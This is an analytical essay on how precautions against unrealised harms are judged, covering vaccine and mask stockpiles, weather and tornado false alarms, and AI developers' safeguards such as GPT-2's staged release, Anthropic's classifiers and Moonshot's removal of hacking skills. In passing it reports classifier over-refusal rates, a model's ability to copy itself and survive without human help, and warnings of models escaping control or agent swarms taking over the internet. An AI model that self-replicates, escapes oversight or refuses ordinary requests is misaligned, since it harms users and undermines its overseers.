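People most often cite France when they argue that mocking one precaution leaves a country unprotected later. In 2009 the health minister, Roselyne Bachelot, ordered 94 million doses of vaccine, enough to give two doses to 47 million people, or almost three quarters of the population. Fewer than one person in ten was vaccinated, and in January 2010 the government cancelled 50 million doses. Critics accused Bachelot of panicking and of enriching the drug companies. The Court of Auditors, which examines public spending, criticized the contracts as too rigid, much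 as Hine did in Britain.

The state also held about a billion surgical masks at the time, along with several hundred million of the more protective FFP2 type. When Covid-19 arrived in early 2020, the state had about 117 million surgical masks for adults and almost no FFP2 masks. Doctors and nurses ran short of masks, and many people decided that Bachelot had been right.

The dates suggest that the criticism alone does not explain the fall in the mask stockpile. In 2017, seven years after the row over the vaccines, the state still had more than 700 million surgical masks, and about two thirds of the fall came after that. Tests in 2018 showed that most of the old masks no longer met the required standard, and the health ministry ordered replacements for only a fraction of them. A Senate inquiry in 2020 sharply criticized that decision.

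The FFP2 masks disappeared earlier and for a different reason. In 2013 the government made employers, including hospitals, responsible for protecting their own staff, and it let its own stock expire. Many hospitals did not build up their own stocks. Officials also expected that they could buy masks quickly in an emergency, but this proved impossible when every country wanted them at once and much of the production was in China.

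The row could still have played a part. Officials who remembered what had happened to Bachelot had little reason to ask for hundreds of millions of masks that might never be used, and officials seldom write such motives down. But the critics had attacked the vaccine orders, not the masks, and without any criticism the government would still have faced expiry dates, tight budgets and confusion over who was supposed to buy replacements.

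## How false alarms affect trust in later warnings

Storm warnings are a good source of evidence on whether one unnecessary precaution makes people ignore the next, because they come often and many of the same people have to decide each time whether to obey. After a needless influenza programme, a government may wait decades to learn whether it has changed how people respond to the next one.

In June 2026, Wellington declared a state of emergency and ordered people to leave homes on the coast because forecasters expected dangerous waves, and hundreds left. One buoy recorded a wave of about 10 metres, but the sea did little damage, and critics asked whether the city had overreacted and would make people tired of warnings. In *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems*, Eaves, Dyer and Renwick (2026) replied that research generally finds people still respond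 after a false alarm if they understand the basis for the warning, although the research is more divided than that.

### Choosing when to warn

Forecasters rarely know whether a storm will strike, so they have to choose how likely it must be before they warn people. If they set a lower threshold, they miss fewer storms but raise more false alarms. Only better forecasts can reduce both kinds of error at once.

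Meteorologists often use the cost-loss rule to set the threshold. If protection costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L*, people should protect themselves when the probability *p* of the event satisfies

*p* > *C* / *L*.

By this rule, the $10 safeguard against a loss of $400 was worth buying whenever the chance of the loss was above 2.5%. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the rule to Aesop's fable, in which a shepherd boy raises false alarms until the villagers stop coming. Each time six villagers run to help, they lose work worth $60 in total, and a wolf would kill sheep worth $600. The boy should therefore shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 60/600, or 10%. If the chance were usually just above 10%, almost 90% of his warnings would be false, but the villagers would still be better off coming every time.

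The rule assumes that people obey. Roulston and Smith also consider villagers who respond less often when the boy shouts at lower probabilities. In their simplest version, the villagers' response rate equals the boy's threshold, so they respond to 10% of warnings if his threshold is 10%. If every probability from 0 to 100% is equally common, the formula puts his best threshold at about 59%. The village then loses an average of about $199 each time he decides whether to shout, compared with $276 if his threshold stays at 10%. If everyone obeyed, the average loss at the 10% threshold would be $57.

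When protection is very cheap compared with the loss, the best threshold in this version is 58%, close to the 60% that Britain's Met Office was using for early warnings of severe weather. But Roulston and Smith chose the link between threshold and obedience for its simplicity, and they say the real one is poorly understood. They also found that adjusting the threshold helps little when people respond only to near-certain forecasts and such forecasts are rare, as they usually are for extreme events.

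### An experiment with icy roads

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) measured how false alarms change people's decisions in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, and LeClerc (2014) gives the details in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*. The results cover 354 psychology students who each played the manager of a road maintenance company for 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night brought a $5,000 penalty, so salting made sense whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%.

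Most students got advice from a computer, which recommended salting at a different threshold for each group. The temperature fell to freezing on 18 of the 60 nights.

| Threshold for advising salt | Nights with advice to salt | False alarms | Freezing nights missed | Trust in the forecasts (1 to 6) | Compliance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| **20%** | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
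| **30%** | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| **40%** | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

A compliance score of 1 means that students who saw the advice made the recommended choices no more often than students who didn't. When the false alarm rate rose from 64% to 68%, students trusted the forecasts less, followed the advice less and made worse decisions. LeClerc and Joslyn called the effect moderate, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). Lowering the rate from 64% to 60% made no significant difference. At the highest threshold, students gave the forecasts their highest trust rating but ignored the advice, which missed most of the freezing nights.

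The four false alarm rates were close together, so the experiment can't show how people would treat a source that was usually right. The low score in the top row may also have a simpler explanation than lost trust, since a manager advised to salt on 56 nights out of 60 learns almost nothing about which nights are dangerous.

Giving students the probability of freezing worked better than reducing false alarms. With the threshold at 20%, adding the probability raised the compliance score from 1.11 to 1.20 and improved students' decisions. Bolton and Katok's *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (2018) found a similar result in a game where players could pay to avoid a possible loss. False alarms did more damage to plain recommendations than to forecasts that gave a probability. Explaining how the recommendations were calculated did little to make up for the missing probabilities.

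Missed events also damage trust. The science magazine Nautilus describes an online experiment by Katharina Hembach-Stunden and colleagues in which people paid for protection against extreme seasons. People whose forecasts often gave false alarms bought less protection than those with more accurate forecasts. People whose forecasts often missed extreme seasons bought more, even after a forecast of safety, because they had stopped believing it.

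### Tornado warnings

About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in parts of the country with different false alarm rates. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher (an ordinary difference between places), a tornado was expected to kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more, after adjusting for other factors.

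Simmons and Sutter counted casualties but did not observe whether anyone ignored a warning, so some unmeasured difference between areas could explain part of the result. They also found that the harm from false alarms was about as large as the benefit of earlier warnings, which suggests that forecasters could not save lives just by changing the threshold for issuing warnings.

Forecasters have since raised the threshold for issuing tornado warnings. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, they now issue fewer false alarms but miss more tornadoes and give people less time to take cover. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms has merit, although his own estimates imply that raising the threshold would save few lives. Reducing false alarms does save people time, and *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the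 Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year, worth $2.7 billion, under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed people within a month of a tornado warning about what they had done during it. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have protected themselves. The researchers estimated that a false alarm rate 10 percentage points higher lowered the odds of taking some protective action by about 18%. Yet most people did not know how common false alarms were. On a scale from 1 ("never") to 10 ("very frequent"), about 65% rated their frequency as 1 or 2, although the true rate in most areas was above 50%.

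Other surveys have produced different results. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no link between a county's actual false alarm rate and whether people in the southeastern United States protected themselves from tornadoes. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter, perhaps because those who shelter every time have more reason to notice when no tornado comes. In a survey of 997 people in Japan's Kyushu region, *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* found that people who thought false alarms were common were less likely to evacuate, though the link was weaker among those who felt pleased or relieved when a flood did not come.

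### People who evacuated for nothing

The best-known study of needless hurricane evacuations found little sign that they caused resentment, even though leaving home is a much greater burden than spending half an hour in a cellar. In 1996, the governor of South Carolina ordered almost identical evacuations of the coast for two hurricanes, Bertha and Fran, and both came ashore in North Carolina instead. The geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter interviewed residents less than two weeks after Fran. They reported in *Crying Wolf* (1998) that 42% of the residents had left for Bertha and 60% for Fran, and that 76% had made the same choice both times.

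Fran was the stronger storm, so the rise doesn't prove that the first false alarm had no effect. Without Bertha, even more people might have left. But residents' reasons also suggest that the effect was small. Of the 21% who said they would stay for a future hurricane, only a few mentioned the recent false alarms. Most thought their homes were safe, and 81% had stayed for both Bertha and Fran.

When asked for the most reliable source of information, 15% to 18% of residents named the Weather Channel and only 6% to 8% named the governor's office. Almost half said that their next decision would depend on circumstances, but fewer than 2% of these mentioned an official order. Dow concluded that officials had lost much of their credibility, though without interviews from before Bertha it is hard to know how much they had before.

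The effect of false alarms is worse after repeated evacuations. *Behavioral Fatigue*, a review of research on whether people tire of protective measures, says there are many reports of people dying in hurricanes, wildfires and mudslides because they stopped obeying warnings after several false alarms. Some of this may be due to tiredness rather than distrust, since evacuating is exhausting even for people who believe every warning.

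Carnation, a town below a large dam in Washington State, had eight false alarms in four years. In July 2020 a crew working on the sirens set them off by accident, and a recorded voice announced that the dam had failed. People fled and the roads jammed. Nautilus reports that the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time the alarm sounded and found that nobody was coming. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. But the local senior centre says it is better prepared than before.

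### Why the findings differ

Some of the disagreement comes from how often people had experienced false alarms. South Carolinians deciding whether to evacuate for Hurricane Fran had experienced just one recently, whereas people in parts of the United States hear false tornado warnings year after year. However, a weaker response to later warnings is not always an effect of repetition. *Use of mobile phone data to measure behavioral response* tracked 580,000 phones during the 2024 wildfires in Valparaíso, Chile. The first alerts prompted a rapid evacuation and later ones had less effect, but many people had already left by then, and the alerts concerned real fires.

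People also find it easier to forgive a false alarm when they can see what caused it. Television viewers could follow Hurricanes Bertha and Fran and see them hit the next state. When a tornado fails to form, there may be nothing to see, and Trainor and colleagues point out that nobody officially tells the public that the warning was a false alarm or why. In their survey, 41% of people defined a false alarm as a reasonable warning about something that then did not happen, while 35% defined it as a warning issued without good cause. Another 7% described a test or malfunction of the warning system, which is closest to what happened in Carnation.

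Explaining false alarms may help, as Eaves and colleagues argue. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) recommends openness to limit scepticism. The experiments suggest that agencies should give the probability in advance instead of only defending their method. People told that the chance of flooding is 30% have less reason to feel deceived if no flood comes.

The studies also measure different things. Simmons and Sutter counted deaths, Trainor and colleagues asked about recent behaviour, and Dow and Cutter relied partly on what people expected to do next time. No study has compared the effects of repetition, visible near misses and explanation, so their relative importance is still unknown.

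### Judging one false alarm and judging many

A single needless evacuation probably does little harm to trust in the next warning, and people may even come to approve of it. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* notes that people later judged the 1976 evacuation around the Caribbean volcano La Soufrière justified, although the feared eruption never came. It contrasts this with the lasting criticism of officials who failed to warn people at Japan's Mount Ontake in 2014 and New Zealand's Whakaari in 2019.

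Politics can make people less forgiving of false alarms. In April 2026, some councils in New Zealand's Hawke's Bay declared emergencies before a cyclone whose path was uncertain. One mayor refused to join them and suggested the country was becoming "woke" about such declarations. Eaves and colleagues think that in disputes like this, people are losing trust in institutions more than they are tiring of warnings. They want public reviews after each event, which California already requires, and want communities to help choose the thresholds for action.

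When false alarms are frequent, whoever sets the threshold should count the lost trust as a cost. In the wolf example, suppose that each false alarm makes the villagers 5 percentage points less likely to come for the next real wolf. Staying away from a real wolf costs them $540 more than coming, so each false alarm has a hidden cost of 0.05 × $540 = $27. The boy should then shout if

600*p* > 60 + 27(1 − *p*),

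which means a probability above about 14%, instead of 10%. If each false alarm made them 50 points less likely to come, the threshold would be about 38%. The moderate effects in the salting experiment suggest a small adjustment, while a town like Carnation may need a large one.

A long record of warnings also lets a reviewer check the forecasts, which is impossible with a single levee or vaccine order. In the salting experiment, the average forecast chance of freezing was 29%, which implies about 17 freezing nights out of 60, and there were 18. The forecasts were sound, and the 20% threshold for salting was the best policy available given the costs. An auditor who looked only at false alarms would still have criticized it, because 64% of the advice to salt proved unnecessary.

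## How AI developers' precautions are judged, and how developers respond

AI developers also take precautions against harms that may never happen, such as delaying a new model, blocking some of the requests it receives, or leaving dangerous material out of its training data. A weather service can check its warnings against years of weather records, but AI developers have taken only a few well-known precautions, so critics and defenders keep arguing about the same ones.

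### Nine months without GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a small research company in San Francisco, announced GPT-2, a language model (a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word). OpenAI kept the full model to itself and released a version about 8% of its size. It said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it did this because people could use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or mass-produce spam and abuse.

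In explaining this decision, the company's staff wrote that they were "not sure that it is the right decision today" and that other researchers could build a copy of the model. They hoped to limit who did so at first and to give people time to discuss what such models would mean.

VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat* reported the first reactions to OpenAI's decision to withhold its full language model. François Chollet, who created a popular AI software library, was among those who called it fearmongering and a publicity stunt. Anima Anandkumar of the chip company Nvidia thought it would hurt students and researchers with few resources and do little to stop malicious groups. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company on the grounds that fake media had never been so easy to make.

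OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages. It published a version about a quarter of the full size in May, a half-size version in August, and the full model in November. Meanwhile, its staff shared the larger versions with outside researchers and watched online forums for signs of misuse. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) report in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that some people discussed misusing GPT-2 but showed little technical skill, and that the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues think media coverage of OpenAI's own announcement had prompted the discussion. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, published with the full model, reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

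Taking a precaution usually makes it hard to tell whether it was needed. A staged release preserves some evidence, because the effects of each smaller model help predict the danger of the next. When OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text from different versions. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the half-size model that had been public since August. If the half-size model had caused no visible trouble, the full one probably would not either. However, OpenAI could not monitor what governments or skilled criminals did in private, and another group of its partners showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda.

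The main drawback was that most outsiders could not study the full model during the delay. Vanya Cohen, who had rebuilt GPT-2 while at Brown University, told MIT Technology Review that withholding it held back work on detecting fake text more than it held back copying (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019). By August, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a similar model more than five times as large.

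Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that OpenAI's staged release was not much use because others could copy the model so easily, but that it set a precedent by giving future projects an alternative to releasing everything at once. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had released its own model in stages, approved of OpenAI's intentions but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

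The full GPT-2 model has been public for seven years. Unlike officials who build a flood wall, OpenAI removed its protection and could see what followed, so it is hard to argue that only the precaution had kept GPT-2 from doing great harm. Willison (2024) notes in *GPT-2 five years later* that anyone could by then train a model of that class for about $20. Willison was discussing an essay by Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, who compared the problem to financial trading, where someone can be right about what is coming but still unlikely to get the timing right. In a passage quoted in *GPT2 five years on*, Clark concludes that it is better to push for a few policies that would be good in any future than to bet on one confident model of a risk.

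### Protections against an unconfirmed danger

Clark later joined Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to strengthen its safeguards as its models became more capable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version sorted the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic committed to pausing if a model was about to reach the next level before adequate safeguards were ready.

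In May 2025 Anthropic activated the third level, ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4. These protections are for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* that it had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but was acting as a precaution because it could not rule this out as it had for earlier models. It said it might remove or adjust the protections if further study showed that the model had not crossed the threshold.

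The protections include classifiers, separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic also pays outsiders to look for ways around them, and it tightened its security to make the model harder to steal.

An early version of the screening added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and made it refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests, or about one in 260, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). A company that spent $1 billion a year on running its models would pay another $237 million to screen everything this way. In January 2026, Anthropic researchers described a cheaper design in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, with a refusal rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000. The early figures therefore overstated the lasting cost, much as early estimates for Year 2000 repairs did before automated tools arrived.

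One early complaint was that Anthropic had been too lax. Eight days before the launch, it had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that the company had weakened the standard just before it had to meet it. Anthropic explained in its policy's changelog that it thought the danger at this level came from large numbers of people getting around the classifiers, and that the few employees who might be able to steal the model added little. That may be correct, but a company struggling to meet its own standard would also have had an incentive to narrow it.

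Nobody can say whether Opus 4 needed the protections, since an absence of incidents would look the same either way. Anthropic has kept them, and in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, it promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections and apply them to a wider range of uses. But its models had become much more capable by then, so this doesn't show whether Opus 4 needed the protections.

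### Keeping Mythos Preview from the public

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered unusually good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. It gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. It also offered up to $100 million of free use, on top of whatever revenue it lost by not selling the model more widely.

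The decision reminded people of GPT-2. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* said that the industry had been dismissive in 2019, but that this time there was real evidence, thousands of software flaws. One sceptic, quoted in Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, thought the announcement seemed "overhyped", partly because outsiders could not test the model. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, had drawn complaints of alarmism with his own video on Mythos. After two weeks of argument he was still undecided, putting himself at "50/50" in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*

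Britain's AI Security Institute was able to test Claude Mythos Preview. Its write-up, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, describes the model as more capable than earlier ones, especially in simulated multi-stage attacks. But Quinn, of the news site Digit, stressed that the institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review combined about 15 tests, most of which measure how well a model can exploit known flaws. On that combined measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already on general release, was about three months ahead.

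Sceptics had argued that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many tests and had not caused a disaster. Epoch AI found two problems with the comparison. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave to its partners, and several tests were too easy for both models to show a difference between them.

The evidence on finding new flaws was weaker. Serious flaws on record at 21 notable organisations were 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. However, these organisations had suddenly begun spending far more on looking for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones. In curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and made four false reports. Curl's lead developer saw no sign that it was better than the AI tools the project had used before. Those tools may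 have left little to find, which would suggest that earlier models were already good at finding flaws.

These results support a restriction of a few months. If other developers kept to the trend, they would have reached the same level around November 2026, or between July 2026 and May 2027 using Epoch AI's full range. Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale earlier than that, on 9 June, about nine weeks after the announcement. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model.

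The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* calls Anthropic's restrictions "excessive and likely counterproductive" because they concentrate power in a few companies, while governments spend too little on making computer systems harder to attack. This objection would apply even if Anthropic was right about how dangerous the model was.

In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in attacks using AI since September, according to CyberScoop. Attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access. The centre considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

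This supports the general warning that AI would help attackers, but it is weak evidence of whether the restriction in April helped. The restriction could have prevented worse attacks by giving defenders a head start, or it could have made no difference. A better test would compare software that Anthropic's partners had repaired by September with similar software that nobody had checked.

### Removing a skill before release

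Moonshot, a Chinese developer, publishes its models' weights, the files that let other people run and modify a model on their own computers. It cannot recall these files or screen what people do with them, so any safeguard has to be built into the model before release. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the company removed cyber-related material from the training data and exercises but kept general coding tasks.

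*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured the effect. The model received a short hint and the source code of a program with a recently disclosed flaw, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model chose. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of these tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%. The failure rate therefore doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model could still exploit most of the flaws. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

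The benefit also depends on what else attackers can download. On the same test, an open model from the rival company DeepSeek scored 85.7%. Without the removal, Kimi would have scored 4.8 points higher than DeepSeek's model, so Moonshot denied attackers roughly that much improvement rather than the full 9.5 points.

The safeguard's drawbacks are harder to measure. The released model scored 65.7% on one coding test, close to the 66.4% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, so removing its hacking skill evidently did not ruin its coding ability. But because the test compares two companies' models, it doesn't show how the same model would have scored without the safeguard. The lost hacking skill also makes the model less useful to anyone who wants to test their own software, a purpose for which Moonshot argues open models are valuable.

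AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company curbed this ability because it did not want its published weights to advance "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Under this standard, Moonshot can release a model that is better at hacking if other companies' public models become better at it first.

### The dispute in autumn 2026

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher who stayed at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years above 10%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents (programs that act on their own) might be able to take over the internet.

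Critics responded by listing earlier alarms. In *Some of All Fears*, Sharp (2026) writes that Amodei was among the OpenAI researchers who believed in 2019 that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release. Amodei was one of the seven people credited with the original announcement. But they had written that they were not sure they were right, and Sharp presents their tentative experiment as a confident prediction that failed.

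In *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, Lind (2026) argues that governments should apply existing laws, with some changes, to each use of AI instead of rushing to regulate the technology as a whole. The comparison with Covid-19 will mainly persuade people who already think the Covid-19 measures were excessive.

Some critics of the warnings want more safeguards. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for a campaign that wants stricter rules, accuses AI companies of using scary predictions as advertising. He complains that their exaggerations make people doubt the serious risks, which he says include AI-built biological weapons. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, likewise objects to the industry setting the terms of the debate.

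Ball also reports a reply from Geoffrey Hinton, who told the BBC that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". Hinton won a Nobel prize for his work on AI and left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about AI's dangers. Because he no longer works for a company that could profit from the publicity, his view is harder to dismiss as advertising, but it is still an expert's opinion and doesn't test the forecast.

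Jones writes that none of the industry's alarms have come true. That is a fair complaint about forecasts whose deadlines have passed, and people who hear enough false alarms may stop listening, as they sometimes do with tornado warnings. But a ten-year forecast made in September cannot have failed by October. Amodei's warning about the internet will be easier to judge, because its period ends in September 2027. Even if no such swarm has appeared by then, that would not prove him wrong, because he warned only that one might become possible.

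Warnings of extinction also cannot be vindicated in hindsight. Even if Hubinger's 10% is right, the next ten years will probably pass without extinction, and if they don't, nobody will survive to confirm the warning. Anyone who looks back on such a warning will therefore see that it did not come true. Sharp has a point when he calls these fears unfalsifiable, since nobody can build a good record by predicting extinction. Supporters have to rely on other evidence, such as tests of what the models can do and records of how they behave.

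President Trump's public position on AI risk shifted back and forth. On 14 September, according to the Associated Press, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". Five days later, as Lind reports, he promised an "AI Force" and said the government would use the existing justice system to look for wrongdoing. In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying that he did not mind guardrails, provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. Two weeks later, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". He had begun to take the risks more seriously, at least in public, but had not accepted that they called for strict new rules.

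Polls suggest that the public leans towards more caution. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 58% of American adults were more worried about the government not going far enough in regulating AI than about it going too far. Jones cites a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, in which 89% supported regulation. However, both results concern what governments should do, and someone can want stricter laws and still think that Anthropic exaggerated the danger of its own product.

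### When developers allow themselves to relax

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. One executive said it made no sense to make "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost reports that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

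Anthropic argues in its current policy that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

A rival can reduce the value of a developer's safeguard. The safeguard in the first section costs 10 and removes a 5% chance of losing 400, so it is worth 20. Suppose the danger comes from people who misuse the developer's model, and three quarters of them would switch to a rival's unprotected model if blocked. The safeguard would then remove only a 1.25% chance of harm and be worth 5, half its price. If the rival adopted the same safeguard, nobody could switch, and the developer's safeguard would be worth 20 again.

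This reasoning fits misuse better than accidents. If a developer's model might escape control, a safeguard against that is just as useful when a rival is careless, because the risk from the rival adds to the developer's own.

Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend on its rivals. These promises apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress.

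| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| **It is clearly ahead of every rival** | To delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| **Every rival with such a model has strong safeguards** | To match or exceed them, and to delay until it does |
| **One rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost** | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
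| **Rivals go ahead with weak safeguards** | No promise to delay, though it may still choose to |

In the last case, Anthropic may defend a decision to go ahead by arguing that its model adds little to the risk from other developers' models. If it relies heavily on that argument, its board and a separate trust that oversees the company must approve the risk assessment. Anthropic must also publish a comparison of its safeguards with its rivals', although it can redact parts.

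OpenAI gave itself a similar option in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own. Before doing so, it promises to confirm that the risks have changed, announce the reduction publicly, and check that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

Developers can also relax a safeguard because they decide it is unnecessary. Anthropic lists several such changes in its policy's changelog. In October 2024 it stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as an automatic trigger for ASL-3 protections, because it had concluded that the ability did not require them at the level it had first set. It also dropped a promise to stop people from training their own models on the output of its less capable ones, since those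 models were not yet dangerous enough to require it. It raised the maximum interval between full safety assessments from three months to six, because frequent testing had left its staff too little time to improve the tests.

Anthropic justified each change by what it had learned about the danger or the safeguard, not by arguing that a precaution was unnecessary because nothing had happened. But the company writes the explanations itself, and each change made its work easier or cheaper. Under the current policy, it can depart from the safeguards described in its risk reports if it tracks and reports the changes. Anthropic says it should make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk.

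### Penalties for too little caution

Courts and regulators mostly push developers toward more precaution. In October 2026, eight American states sued OpenAI for allegedly presenting ChatGPT as safe when it was not, and more than a dozen private suits were already under way, according to Tech Policy Press. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, has argued that law enforcers can already charge companies and their chief executives for releasing dangerous products. Since August 2026, European Union regulators have been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, according to The Next Web.

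GovAI notes that voluntary frameworks like Anthropic's also served as a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the European Union. Where a law requires a safeguard, a company can no longer drop it just because a rival does without it.

Nobody sued OpenAI for holding back GPT-2, but a developer that is too careful loses customers to its rivals. In the simple model of a decision maker choosing a safeguard, the developer bears the full price *c* itself, including lost sales, unlike an official who spends public money on a levee. Criticism for waste may then matter little by comparison.

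Regulation can also influence developers without a formal order. A week before Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, China proposed to ban exports of AI technology that generates malicious software and to restrict tools that help find security flaws. The proposal can hardly have prompted Moonshot to remove the hacking material, because the company had to do that during training. Moonshot may have expected such rules, but it cited the danger of publishing the model's weights.

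### Whether criticism has reduced safety spending

No direct evidence shows that criticism of needless caution has reduced any AI developer's spending on safety. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI cited ridicule as a reason for relaxing its precautions. Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause is the clearest documented retreat, and the company attributed it to competition and weak regulation. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model after finding little misuse and seeing others copy it.

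The mockery over GPT-2 does not seem to have deterred everyone. Other developers, including Etzioni's institute and the software company Hugging Face, copied the staged release, and Hugging Face held back a large model of its own. A student in Munich who had rebuilt GPT-2 decided not to publish it after talking to researchers. Amodei, whom critics had accused of crying wolf over GPT-2, was running Anthropic seven years later when it kept Mythos Preview from the public. But people who started Anthropic because they worried about AI may be unusually hard to embarrass, so other developers could have reacted differently.

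Criticism could still have had an effect that the companies do not mention. An executive who dropped a safeguard because people laughed at it would probably prefer to blame competitors. Criticism could also persuade politicians that the danger is exaggerated, making them less likely to impose common rules, and Anthropic cites the lack of such rules as a reason for promising less. Both explanations are plausible inferences, but nobody has documented either for a particular safeguard.

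## Ways of judging the reasoning instead of the outcome

A year without incidents is weak evidence about a safeguard's value, so a fair auditor has to ask how the buyer decided on it. People can be held accountable only for how they reached a decision (process accountability) or only for its result (outcome accountability). Most organisations mix the two. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) describes heated arguments about the right mix in schools, hospitals and intelligence agencies. A school, for example, can judge its teachers by their lesson plans or by their pupils' test scores.

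### What accountability does to judgement

Early experiments mostly favoured process accountability. In one published by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates in 1996, people judged the attitudes of others. Some expected an interview about how they had made their judgements, and others could earn a bonus for accuracy. Those expecting an interview gave better-calibrated probabilities, meaning that things they called 70% likely were true closer to 70% of the time. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball player, which adds pressure but no guidance.

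Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research on accountability in 1999. Tetlock later told Beck (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. Accountability helps when people know before they decide that they will have to explain themselves to an audience they respect, don't know what that audience thinks, and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

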